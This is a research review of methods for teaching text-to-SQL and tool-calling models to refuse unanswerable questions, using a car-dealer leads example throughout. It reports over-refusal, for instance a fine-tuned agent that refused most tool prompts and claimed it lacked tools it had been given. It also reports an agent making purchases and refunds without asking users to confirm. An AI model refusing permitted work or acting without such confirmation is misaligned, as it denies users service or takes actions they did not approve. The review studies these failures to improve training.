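2. It checks whether anything necessary is missing.
3. It writes one of two conclusions, "answerable" or "unanswerable".
4. After "unanswerable", the trace must end at once, and the response explains why there is no definite answer. After "answerable", the model goes on to solve the problem.

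In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The question is how many slices remain. The model writes that the problem doesn't give the total number of slices, answers "unanswerable", and names the total as the missing item.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 1,091 examples. GPT-5.2 wrote them knowing whether each question was answerable, much as the teacher model in BAR-SQL knew the correct response. Then comes GRPO, with eight responses per question and four parts to the reward:

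- **Format:** 1 point if the trace follows the required order.
- **Consistency:** 1 point if the final response matches the conclusion in the trace, meaning a refusal after "unanswerable" or an answer after "answerable".
- **Task:** 1 point for a correct answer or a correct refusal, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for a false refusal. This part counts only if the response has earned the other two points.
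- **Length:** between −0.1 and +0.1, and only for failures. Among forced answers, shorter responses score higher. Among failures on answerable questions, longer ones do.

With a valid format and before the length adjustment, the totals are:

| Conclusion in the trace | Final response | Information missing | Question answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Refuses | 3 | 1 |
| Unanswerable | Answers anyway | 1 | 1 |
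| Answerable | Answers correctly | – | 3 |
| Answerable | Answers wrongly or without support | 2 | 2 |
| Answerable | Refuses | 1 | 1 |

Under this reward, a model that notices the gap and answers anyway receives less reward than one that never notices. This strongly encourages the trace and the response to agree, but a model can make them agree either by refusing whenever it concludes "unanswerable" or by writing "answerable" whenever it is going to answer.

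The two models' results differ in a way that fits this. After Judge-Then-Solve training, both abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they noticed a gap. DeepSeek noticed the gap in 88.7% of the faulty questions, compared with 64.7% after plain GRPO, and refused 88.5% of them. Qwen noticed it in 72.9%, slightly more or slightly less than before depending on which of the two earlier figures is right, and refused 72.4%. Qwen still answered more than a quarter of the faulty questions, now almost always without noticing the gap.

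The 99% figure partly reflects the required format, which leaves the model little room to write "unanswerable" and then answer anyway. The overall refusal rates are better evidence that the method works. The length reward also seems to help. Without it, the refusal rate was 79.7% for DeepSeek and 67.7% for Qwen, although Gu and colleagues trained each version only once.

The method has a cost on answerable questions, and it is probably larger than the paper suggests. Gu and colleagues describe a mild trade-off, with DeepSeek's correct rate falling from 91.8% to 86.8%. But their judge scores correctness after setting refusals aside. One intermediate version of Qwen answered 76.8% of questions and had a correct rate of 89.0%, which is possible only if that rate leaves out the refusals. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all answerable questions that each model got right:

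| Model | Answered | Correct when it answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untrained | 100% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, plain GRPO | 99.4% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 92.4% | 86.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen, untrained | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, plain GRPO | 99.0% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 94.7% | 93.4% | 88.4% |

On this reading, the models lost 9 to 12 correct answers per hundred, and false refusals explain only part of the loss. Responses to answerable questions also became shorter, by half for DeepSeek and by more than two thirds for Qwen, so the models may have been cutting useful reasoning. Gu and colleagues think the trade-off is worthwhile in medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal. They didn't test the method on databases.

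### A gate that reads the model's internal state

Judge-Then-Solve still relies on the model to write the right conclusion. Ren and colleagues argue that a text-to-SQL system shouldn't depend on this, because a model that is inventing a plausible query is also likely to miss its instruction to refuse. Nor do they want to generate several queries and see whether they agree, since that is slow and may mean running doubtful queries on a live database. Their method, LatentRefusal, makes the decision before the model writes any SQL:

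1. The system gives the schema and the question to an ordinary language model, whose weights stay frozen.
2. It takes the hidden states from a layer near the middle.
3. A small separate classifier, called a probe, converts them into a probability that the question is answerable.
4. If the probability is below a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the model writes a query.

With *H* for the hidden states and *g* for the probe, the rule is

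$$\hat{p} = g(H), \qquad \text{refuse if } \hat{p} < \tau$$

The developers choose the threshold τ on separate data, for instance to catch as many unanswerable questions as possible while keeping false refusals below a set limit. They can change it later without retraining. Because a score below τ always triggers a refusal, the system never flags a question as unanswerable and then answers it anyway.

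Most of the prompt is schema, and a single unmatched word may be the only sign of a problem. Ren and colleagues therefore gave the probe a gate that can suppress irrelevant parts of the input. On TriageSQL, the full probe reached an F1 score of 87.1%, versus 70.4% for a simple linear classifier.

They tested the method on two frozen models and four datasets, one of which isn't a database task at all:

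| Dataset | Content | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | DeepSeek-Chat, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Enterprise | Chinese company questions from six business areas | 99.6% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| AMBROSIA | Clear and ambiguous versions of database questions | 80.2% | 80.9% | 70.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 86.6% | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| TriageSQL | Database questions, simplified to two classes | 87.7% | 87.1% | 77.8% |
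| Average F1 | | 88.5% | 88.8% | 83.2% |

The score of nearly 100% on company questions is weak evidence that the model refuses when a definition is missing. Prompting alone scored 97.2% on them, which suggests that the unanswerable questions are easy to spot. The examples in the researchers' prompt are easy ones, such as whether an employee will resign or how capable an employee is. The dataset is private, so outsiders can't check how many of its questions resemble variant B.

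An F1 score can also hide a high error rate on one class. In a test of different layers on TriageSQL, the best layer had a precision of 77.2%, a recall of 99.8% and an accuracy of 85.0%. These figures imply an almost even split between the two classes and errors on about 30% of one of them. The paper describes the task as detecting refusals but labels answerable questions as 1 in training, so it isn't clear whether the probe refused about 30% of the answerable questions or let through about 30% of the ones it should have refused.

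The probe adds only about 2 milliseconds to a 52-millisecond pass through the model, and training it takes some 300 examples and ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor. But each group of datasets needs its own probe, and Ren and colleagues list generalisation to other domains as a limitation. The method also needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies that use a model through a commercial interface generally don't have.

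The most worrying limitation of variant B, which the researchers found by inspection, is that the probe sometimes misses a problem when a column's name is close in meaning to what the user wants but logically wrong, such as `gross_profit` for revenue. The field `is_net_leads` poses the same problem. When the probe does refuse, it outputs only a number, so the manager doesn't learn what to ask the data team for.

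### Stopping while the model picks its fields

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, also read hidden states, but during schema linking, the step in which a model lists the tables and columns needed to answer a question. They use classifiers to detect where this list first goes wrong. The model's probabilities were no help because they were close to 1 for both correct and incorrect choices.

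Each classifier reads one layer, and the system combines the five best. Calibration on held-out examples guarantees that if each classifier is allowed to leave out the true label 10% of the time, the combination includes it at least 80% of the time. The guarantee holds on average and assumes that new questions resemble the calibration data, which is a strong assumption for a company that keeps adding tables.

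On the BIRD benchmark, the model alone chose exactly the right tables for 79.7% of questions. With the classifiers, the system abstained on 31.9% of all questions, made up of 19.1% where the model would have been wrong and 12.8% where it would have been right. It therefore caught nearly all the errors, but about two in five of its abstentions were unnecessary. When it didn't abstain, its choice was correct 98.9% of the time.

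Chen and colleagues reduce this drawback by having the system ask a person instead of giving up. The system asks whether a particular table or column is relevant, and if the person says no, it asks for the right one. It asked about roughly a third of the BIRD questions. With those answers, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote correct queries for 64.7% of questions, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method using the same model. Students with no SQL experience could answer most of the system's questions, though they had more trouble with columns in the hardest cases.

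The method does not suit either variant of the car example well. BIRD questions have correct tables and columns, and the system is designed to find them. In variant A, the manager could say that none of the suggested fields identifies a car series, and the system would then ask for the name of a field that does. In variant B, every field in the correct query exists, so schema linking could succeed completely and the classifiers would have no error to detect.

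### Checking the query against approved definitions

A program can also inspect a query after the model has written it. In GROUND, Pillai's system introduced at the start, the company keeps a "semantic layer", a file of approved metrics with their formulas, dimensions, joins and required filters. The model receives the whole file and may reply with a query or with one of four kinds of abstention, such as asking for clarification or rejecting an undefined metric.

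If the model writes a query, ordinary code checks it before it runs. Every table and column must exist, the formula must match the approved one, and the query must count at the right level, such as distinct orders rather than the lines within an order. The code also checks for the required joins, filters and access limits. When a check fails, the model gets a list of the violations and up to three chances to revise the query or abstain. In the main test, only 9 of the 82 questions that called for a query needed a revision. GROUND uses about five times as many tokens as a model that sees only the schema, more because of its long prompt than because of revisions.

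Applied to the car example, checks like these would catch some forced answers and miss others:

| Case | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Variant A: the query filters by the missing `series_name` | Yes, the column doesn't exist |
| Variant A: the query drops the series filter | Only if the rules list a car series as a required filter for this metric |
| Variant B: the prompt lacks the definition, but the semantic layer has it | Yes, if the code can tell which metric the query claims to compute |
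| Variant B: the company has listed the metric as undefined | Yes, if the query names the metric |
| Variant B: the metric has no definition and isn't on the list | No, there is no formula to compare |

The third case can't arise in Pillai's setup, because the model is always given the whole semantic layer. It matters for larger companies, where a search step picks the definitions for each prompt and may miss one. There the check can still use a definition that was left out of the prompt, which no refusal training can enable the model to do.

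In the last case, the outcome depends entirely on the model. Pillai wrote 40 adversarial questions, 16 of them about plausible metrics that were neither defined nor listed as undefined. Asked about "year-over-year change", Claude Opus 4.8 invented a growth formula in all three runs, and the query passed the system's checks. The filter and access rules held in these tests. But the evaluation reuses the checks the system runs, so it shows that the code enforces its rules reliably, not that the rules cover everything.

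A company could stop all the forced answers to variant B by rejecting every calculation that doesn't match an approved formula. But it would then also reject answerable questions that combine approved metrics, such as the one about Zhejiang's share of net new leads.

### Looking for the missing item before refusing

A refusal may be premature if the missing field is in the database and only the prompt lacks it. TRUST-SQL, by Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST-SQL*, starts with no schema at all and trains a model to find what it needs. (It has no connection with the similarly named TrustSQL benchmark.) The model has four kinds of action:

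- **Explore:** query the database for its tables and columns.
- **Propose:** commit to the tables and columns that it has verified.
- **Generate:** write a query and see the result.
- **Confirm:** submit the final query.

In a pilot study with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, invented tables and columns caused 26.4% of the failures when the model could only explore and confirm. Adding the generate step lowered this to 14.2%, and adding the propose step lowered it to 2.8%. As invented names became rarer, the number of queries with the right fields but the wrong logic rose from 268 to 330. A wrong formula for net new leads would be a logic error of this kind.

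After training, the 8-billion-parameter version answered 65.8% of BIRD questions correctly without a schema in its prompt. It scored 65.5% when given the full schema at the start, so it was evidently good at finding the fields it needed.

But none of the four actions is a refusal. If the model explored the database in variant A and found no field for the car series, it would still have to submit something. The reward makes this worse, because a query that runs but returns the wrong result earns 0.2, while one that fails earns nothing. The model also has a limited number of turns, so it might not finish searching a very large database. With a fifth action for declining, and unanswerable questions in training, the model could use the same search to give a much better refusal. "I searched the database and found no field for the car series" would be more informative to the manager than a statement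 about what was in the prompt.

Jian and colleagues search only the database, which wouldn't help with variant B, since a definition is more likely to be in a metric catalogue or a guide. To search there, a system first has to work out what it is looking for. For questions about documents, *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) suggests asking a model several times what information is missing, combining the replies into a single claim, and verifying it. A search of the company's catalogue could serve as the verification.

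### What trained refusal adds

| Method | Variant A | Variant B | Can it name the missing item? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal, as in BAR-SQL | Good results on deleted fields | Untested | Yes, if training rewards it | Training examples and access to the weights |
| LatentRefusal, Ren and colleagues | Plausible, but not separately reported | Likely to miss similar field names | No | A labelled dataset and access to hidden states |
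| Abstention in schema linking, Chen and colleagues | May detect a wrong choice of field | Likely to miss it | It can point to a doubtful table or column | The same, and ideally a person to ask |
| GROUND, Pillai | Catches nonexistent fields | Catches only what the company has defined or listed | Yes, for the rules it checks | A maintained semantic layer |
| TRUST-SQL, Jian and colleagues | Can look for the field but can't refuse | Doesn't look for definitions | Not as it stands | Live access to the database |

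None of these studies compares its method with a trained refusal on the same questions, so the table is based more on how the methods work than on measured results.

The main advantage of a trained refusal is that it can handle a gap nobody anticipated and explain it in the same response. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a problem that defines *x* and then asks for *x*² + *y*. A model can make up a value for *y*, refuse and ask for something irrelevant, or refuse because *y* is undefined. A probe treats the two refusals as the same, and a list of approved terms helps only if somebody thought to include *y*. Training also requires no extra system when the model is used, which matters to a company that runs a small model on its own machines.

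The outside methods are easier to control. A developer can change LatentRefusal's threshold in a minute, while changing how readily a trained model refuses requires retraining it. GROUND's checks always give the same verdict on the same query, and they still apply when the company switches to another model. A search can also make a refusal unnecessary by finding the definition.

These strengths can be combined. For variant B, a system could first search the metric catalogue for "net new leads". If the definition is there, the model writes the query and a program compares its formula with the approved one. If the definition is missing, a model trained to refuse tells the manager so. The model would then have to rely on its own judgement mainly for metrics the company has never written down, which is also where GROUND's checks failed.

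## False refusals and learned shortcuts

A model that refuses variant A may have checked the schema for a car series field and found none, or it may have reacted to some other cue that deleting the field introduced into the prompt. In the second case, the model would still score well on deletion examples, but it would also refuse answerable questions whenever the same cue appeared.

### Cues that can replace checking

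If complete schemas always come with queries and shortened ones with refusals, a model can learn to refuse whenever the schema is short. It can also learn to refuse when it sees a particular name, such as "high-intent leads", which appears in BAR-SQL's examples only with a refusal. The wording of the question can also be a cue, because Tian and colleagues generate their questions from templates, and some templates may appear mostly in refusal examples.

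The car example gives a test for each shortcut:

| What the model may have learned | Test | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse when the schema is short | Delete the dealer's name, which the question doesn't need | Query |
| Write a query when the schema has its usual length | Delete `series_name` and add an unrelated field, such as the dealer's phone number | Refusal |
| Refuse when the question mentions "high-intent leads" | Define them as customers who enquire at least twice about a series in a month | Query, which finds one such customer for the L9, in Jiangsu |
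| Refuse when the name `series_name` is absent | Rename the field `car_line` | Query that uses the new name |
| Refuse questions with a certain wording | Restore the field and repeat the question word for word | Query |
| Write the company's rule from memory | Change the definition of net new leads to count enquiries | Query that returns 4 and 3, not 2 and 3 |

The last test matters for variant B because a model that has seen the definition of net new leads in thousands of training prompts may have memorized it. The model could then write the right query when the definition is missing, and keep writing the same query after the company changes the definition.

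Developers can look for some of these cues before training a large model by training one simple classifier to predict refusals from the questions alone and another to predict them from the schemas alone. If either does much better than chance, the data contain a shortcut.

A penalty for false refusals, like the one in Abstain-R1, can discourage the shortcut only if the training data contains answerable examples that the shortcut would make the model refuse, and the data may contain none.

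### A model that denied having its tools

The most extreme case comes from tool use, where the prompt lists programs that a model can call and the model decides whether to call one. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 21,000 examples. They generated 5,976 of these from tasks for an office assistant that handles email and calendars, and took the other 15,001 from three public collections of tool-use conversations.

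After fine-tuning, success on new office tasks rose from 52.6% to 99.4%. But on 400 simple prompts from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, the fine-tuned model did not call a tool 374 times, while the original model called one every time. In 255 of the 374 responses, the fine-tuned model wrote that it had no access to the tool the prompt had given it. In most of the others, it worked out the answer in prose.

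One refusal score even improved. The benchmark also has 240 prompts where no tool fits the request, and the model correctly declined 230 of these, up from 213. A developer who looked only at this score and the office tasks would have thought the training had gone very well.

Kovalenko and Redchych traced the problem to the public data. About 780 conversations from one collection contained stock phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and in some of them the phrase appeared in the user's message. About 16% of all the training examples opened without a tool call. The researchers' own data also included an arithmetic question answered in prose. They think the model learned from this data to decline anything that looked like a request for a calculation. The office tasks did not reveal the problem because each one either needed a tool or was plainly off-topic.

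The researchers then removed 1,751 public conversations with stock refusals, limited how many conversations could open without a tool call, and dropped the arithmetic question. A model trained on the filtered data again called a tool on all 400 prompts. This is good evidence that the data caused the refusals, but they made all three changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Filtering also removed sensible refusals, leaving only public conversations that contained a tool call. The new model correctly declined only 180 of the 240 prompts with no suitable tool, fewer than the original model did.

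Next they made about 1,000 contrasting pairs, in which the same conversation continued with either a tool call, marked as good, or a stock refusal, marked as bad. They added these to pairs showing other mistakes and tried three training methods. Correct refusals fell to between 140 and 165, compared with 186 for a control model that had the same amount of extra training without the pairs. When they used only the refusal pairs, the model correctly declined just 36% of the prompts with no suitable tool.

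The pairs made the model more likely to call tools in general, and accuracy rose on some prompts that needed a call. But calling a tool was the right choice in every pair, so the pairs could not teach the model when to decline.

### Missing tools and near misses

Kovalenko and Redchych also tested the tool-use equivalent of a deletion example. They removed the tool the request needed from 299 office tasks and made the target response a short refusal naming the missing capability. In a separate version, they added "near misses", prompts that offer tools on the right topic but none that can do the job.

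| Training data | Declined when a tool fitted (of 400) | Declined when none fitted (of 240) | Success with unfamiliar shopping tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 213 | 74.4% |
| With stock refusals | 374 | 230 | 79.0% |
| Filtered | 0 | 180 | 82.6% |
| Filtered, with missing tools | 0 | 180 | 77.9% |
| Filtered, with near misses | 0 | 215 | 73.9% |

The missing-tool examples had no effect on the 240 prompts, though they helped elsewhere. For example, the model less often replied to an email that the supposed sender had never written. But the benchmark always includes a tool with a plausible name. When asked for an external rate of return, a model trained on the filtered data called a function that computes the internal rate of return.

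Variant B poses the same difficulty, because `is_net_leads` looks like what the question needs. A model trained only on examples with deleted fields may therefore learn to refuse variant A but still write a query for variant B.

The near-miss examples worked much better on this benchmark. Kovalenko and Redchych made them by taking public requests, removing the original tools and offering others on a similar topic. The original model declined 3,831 of 6,000 such prompts, and 1,500 of its refusals became training examples. The method therefore restored an ability that the earlier fine-tuning had damaged. It's less clear that the method could teach a model to recognise near misses if the model had never been able to detect them.

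It also increased the number of purchases, cancellations and refunds the model made without asking the user to confirm, from 24 with the filtered data alone to 64. These actions used the shopping tools, which appeared in no training example. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that practice in choosing between calling a tool and declining made the model less likely to ask the user. Training only on queries and refusals might cause a similar problem in variant D, where the model should ask which car series the manager means.

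### Refusal training with helpful and unhelpful documents

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, studied models that answer factual questions with the help of retrieved documents. They first checked which questions a model could answer from memory, then trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B in several ways:

- **No documents:** the target is the answer if the model knows it, and "I don't know" otherwise. This method is called R-tuning.
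- **Unhelpful documents:** the targets follow the same rule, but every prompt contains documents without the answer.
- **Helpful documents:** the documents contain the answer, and the target is always the answer.
- **Mixed:** the unhelpful examples, plus examples with both kinds of document in the prompt, where the target is always the answer.

They tested each version with ten documents per question. Either none of the ten contained the answer, or one did.

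| Training | Refused, no document helps | Refused, one document helps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents (R-tuning) | 71.7% | 7.0% |
| Unhelpful documents | 42.3% | 23.0% |
| Helpful documents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixed | 6.0% | 0.0% |

Zhou and colleagues judge refusals by what the model knows. R-tuning is the worst method by that standard. Given ten useless documents, the R-tuned model refused 67.8% of the questions it could have answered from memory, compared with 35.5% for the untrained model and 27.0% for the model trained with unhelpful documents.

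Whether a model should refuse a question about a company's private definitions depends on whether the context contains them. All the refusals in the middle column would then be right and all those in the last column wrong, which reverses the ranking. R-tuning separates the two situations best, and training with unhelpful documents produces the most false refusals. Zhou and colleagues explain that their refusal-trained models tend to refuse questions they can't answer from memory and to ignore the document that would have helped. A model trained only on incomplete schemas could learn to do the same.

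The mixed version suggests a risk of training on restored pairs. It was trained on the same questions with and without a helpful document, much as restored pairs contain the same question with and without a definition. It made no false refusals, but it almost stopped refusing. One likely reason is that refusals made up only a small part of its training data, since the target was an answer whenever the model knew it, even if the document was unhelpful. Every restored pair for company definitions would include a refusal, so refusals would make up a larger share of the data, but developers would still need to check how often the model refuses when it should and when it shouldn't.

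### Similar examples with opposite labels

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for false refusals that bears directly on restored pairs. It examines models trained to say "I don't know" to questions they had answered wrongly, and introduces a method, CRaFT, to correct two faults in the training data.

The first is a static conflict. Two questions may look almost the same to the model, yet one is labelled with an answer and the other with "I don't know", because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. The model can't separate them, so it starts refusing both. Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the model's hidden states for the questions, written *r* here:

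$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{\left|\{\, i \in D_{\text{idk}} : \max_{j \in D_{\text{ans}}} \cos(r_i, r_j) > \tau \,\}\right|}{|D_{\text{idk}}|}$$

A substantial share of the "I don't know" examples were very similar to an answered example, even with the similarity threshold τ at 0.97. CRaFT reduces this overlap by keeping the answered questions on which the model is most certain and the "I don't know" questions on which it is least certain.

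The second fault, a dynamic conflict, arises because fine-tuning changes what a model can answer while the labels stay the same. In a trial run on multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 improved on 69% of the questions it had initially been likely to get wrong. CRaFT uses such a run to find the questions on which a model improves and drops them from the refusal examples.

Zhu and colleagues say that CRaFT reduces false refusals, but it lowered the share of correct answers in seven of eight comparisons with ordinary refusal training. With Llama 3 on the multiple-choice test, correct answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3% and wrong ones from 21.6% to 9.6%, so the model refused far more often. The combined score rose because wrong answers fell by more than correct ones.

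The diagnosis may still be right, and the two examples in a restored pair are about as similar as examples with opposite labels can be. But the reason for the label in a restored pair is in the prompt, where the model can learn to look for it, while in Zhu and colleagues' data the label depends on what the model happens to know, and nothing in the question explains it. Filtering out restored pairs would remove the examples that best teach the model to check the context. However, if a single field among hundreds barely changes the model's hidden state, the pair could at first act like a static conflict and cause false refusals, so developers should watch the false-refusal rate during training.

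Dynamic conflicts can also occur with deleted definitions. Once a model has memorised the rule for net new leads from the intact prompts, it could write the correct query for variant B, but the label is still a refusal. That label is right because the model can't know whether the memorised rule is still current. Developers can make memorising useless by varying the definition between training examples, so that the model needs the rule in the prompt to write the right query.

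### Changing only the question or only the evidence

*Semantic Flip* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that answer questions about video they have recorded. The method starts with answerable questions and changes one side at a time:

- **Question flip:** the video stays the same, and a language model rewrites the question so that the video can't answer it, for example by adding a false premise.
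- **Video flip:** the question stays the same, and software finds the object it asks about and paints over it in every frame.

A small classifier then learns to refuse both kinds, using a frozen model's hidden states much as LatentRefusal does. Keeping one side unchanged is meant to discourage the classifier from relying on the other side alone. That is a real risk because, on an earlier benchmark of this kind, a simple classifier that read only the question could match a fine-tuned vision model.

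A video flip prevents the classifier from relying on the question alone, since the same question appears with both labels. The rewritten question in a question flip appears only with a refusal, so the classifier could learn to refuse from the question alone. A painted-over video also appears only with a refusal, so the classifier could learn to detect traces of the painting. The main experiment used 3,303 question flips and at most 198 video flips, so most of the refusals could in principle be recognised from the question. *Semantic Flip* has no question-only baseline to show whether the classifier used this shortcut.

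Question flips also provided most of the gain. On a test about where things are on a campus, the classifier's F1 score was 0.949 with question flips alone, 0.687 with video flips alone and 0.956 with both. But the unanswerable test questions were also new, and about half asked for things no video can show, such as a room's temperature. The test therefore favoured a classifier that recognises unsuitable questions.

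The classifier scored 0.711 on the other benchmark, where half of the 380 questions were unanswerable. Refusing every question would have scored 0.667. The classifier caught 82% of the unanswerable questions but also refused 48% of the answerable ones.

Like *Semantic Flip*, BAR-SQL has two kinds of refusal examples. Deleting a field changes only the evidence, as flipping a video does, while asking about an undefined metric changes only the question. Either change can leave a cue that lets the model predict the label. If each refusal example is paired with one that restores the missing definition, the model can no longer predict the label from the question alone. But it can still predict a refusal from a schema without `series_name` if that schema always comes with one.

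To remove both cues, developers can cross two questions with two damaged schemas:

| Question | `series_name` missing from `leads` | `province_id` missing from `leads` |
|---|---|---|
| How many net new leads did the L9 bring in during March? | Refuse | Query: 5 |
| How many enquiries came from each province in March? | Query: 5 for Jiangsu, 4 for Zhejiang | Refuse |

Each question and each schema appears once with a query and once with a refusal, and each schema is missing one field. A model that uses only the question, only the schema or only the schema's length gets two of the four cases right. To do better, it has to compare the fields the question requires with those in the schema. The same design works for definitions, using two metrics and two prompts, each missing one metric's definition.

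### Does the skill carry over to a new schema?

BAR-SQL's test questions come from the same generated collection as its training data, so its high scores show that it can handle new combinations of dates, places, car series and metrics, but not that it can detect a missing field in tables it has never seen, or a field that was never missing in training. Tian and colleagues don't report keeping all versions of a seed question in the same split, so the test may include altered versions of questions in the training data.

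When a company uses the system as intended, a search step finds the schema and definitions for the metric in a question and adds them to the prompt. Staff can change how queries work by updating the fields and definitions. This only works if the model uses the information in each new prompt instead of what it learned about the company in training.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that some of the skill would be lost. On GrailQAbility, models did worse when the missing item was new to them. Kovalenko and Redchych also trained Qwen3-1.7B, the model that BAR-SQL starts from. With the filtered data, it succeeded on 99.0% of office tasks but only 53.6% of tasks with the unfamiliar shopping tools. Adding missing-tool examples lowered the shopping success rate to 45.9%. These examples had a larger effect on Falcon3-3B, which is from another model family. It almost stopped calling the shopping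 tools, and its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

Refusals can also become less selective on unfamiliar material. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on one set of trivia questions and tested it on that set and another. These figures are the share of its answers that were correct when it didn't refuse, calculated from their results:

| Training | Familiar question set | Unfamiliar question set |
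|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 40% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 77% | 40% |
| CRaFT | 80% | 41% |

On the familiar set, the refusals replaced correct and wrong answers in about equal numbers. Only a third of the original model's answers were wrong, so the trained models were somewhat selective. On the unfamiliar set, they refused more than half of the questions, but their remaining answers were hardly more reliable than before, about as if they had refused at random. Llama 2 did better, improving from 29% to 41% with CRaFT on the unfamiliar set, so the loss isn't inevitable.

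*Semantic Flip* reports that its classifier can recognise kinds of unanswerable question absent from its training data. The classifier caught 89% of questions that asked for unavailable information and 68% of requests the robot couldn't carry out. But it also refused 48% of answerable questions, so the 68% is only modestly higher than its baseline refusal rate.

BAR-SQL still needs a test on databases from other companies, each with its own metric definitions. A hospital's database, for example, might specify whether the day of admission counts toward "average length of stay". Researchers would give the model each question with a complete context, with the needed field or definition deleted, with an irrelevant item deleted, and with the needed field renamed. The model should refuse only when the needed field or definition is deleted, and it should name what is missing.

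They should score the versions together. If a model refuses a fixed share *r* of prompts whatever they contain, its chance of handling both halves of a restored pair correctly is at most

$$r(1-r) \le \frac{1}{4}$$

so it can't pass more than about a quarter of the pairs. With separate scoring, the same model could get half of the prompts right, for example by refusing everything.

It would also help to train two models on the same number of examples, one with a single company's schema and the other with dozens of schemas. If both did well on the new databases, BAR-SQL's recipe would already teach a general skill. If only the second did well, developers would need more varied schemas rather than more examples from the same company.
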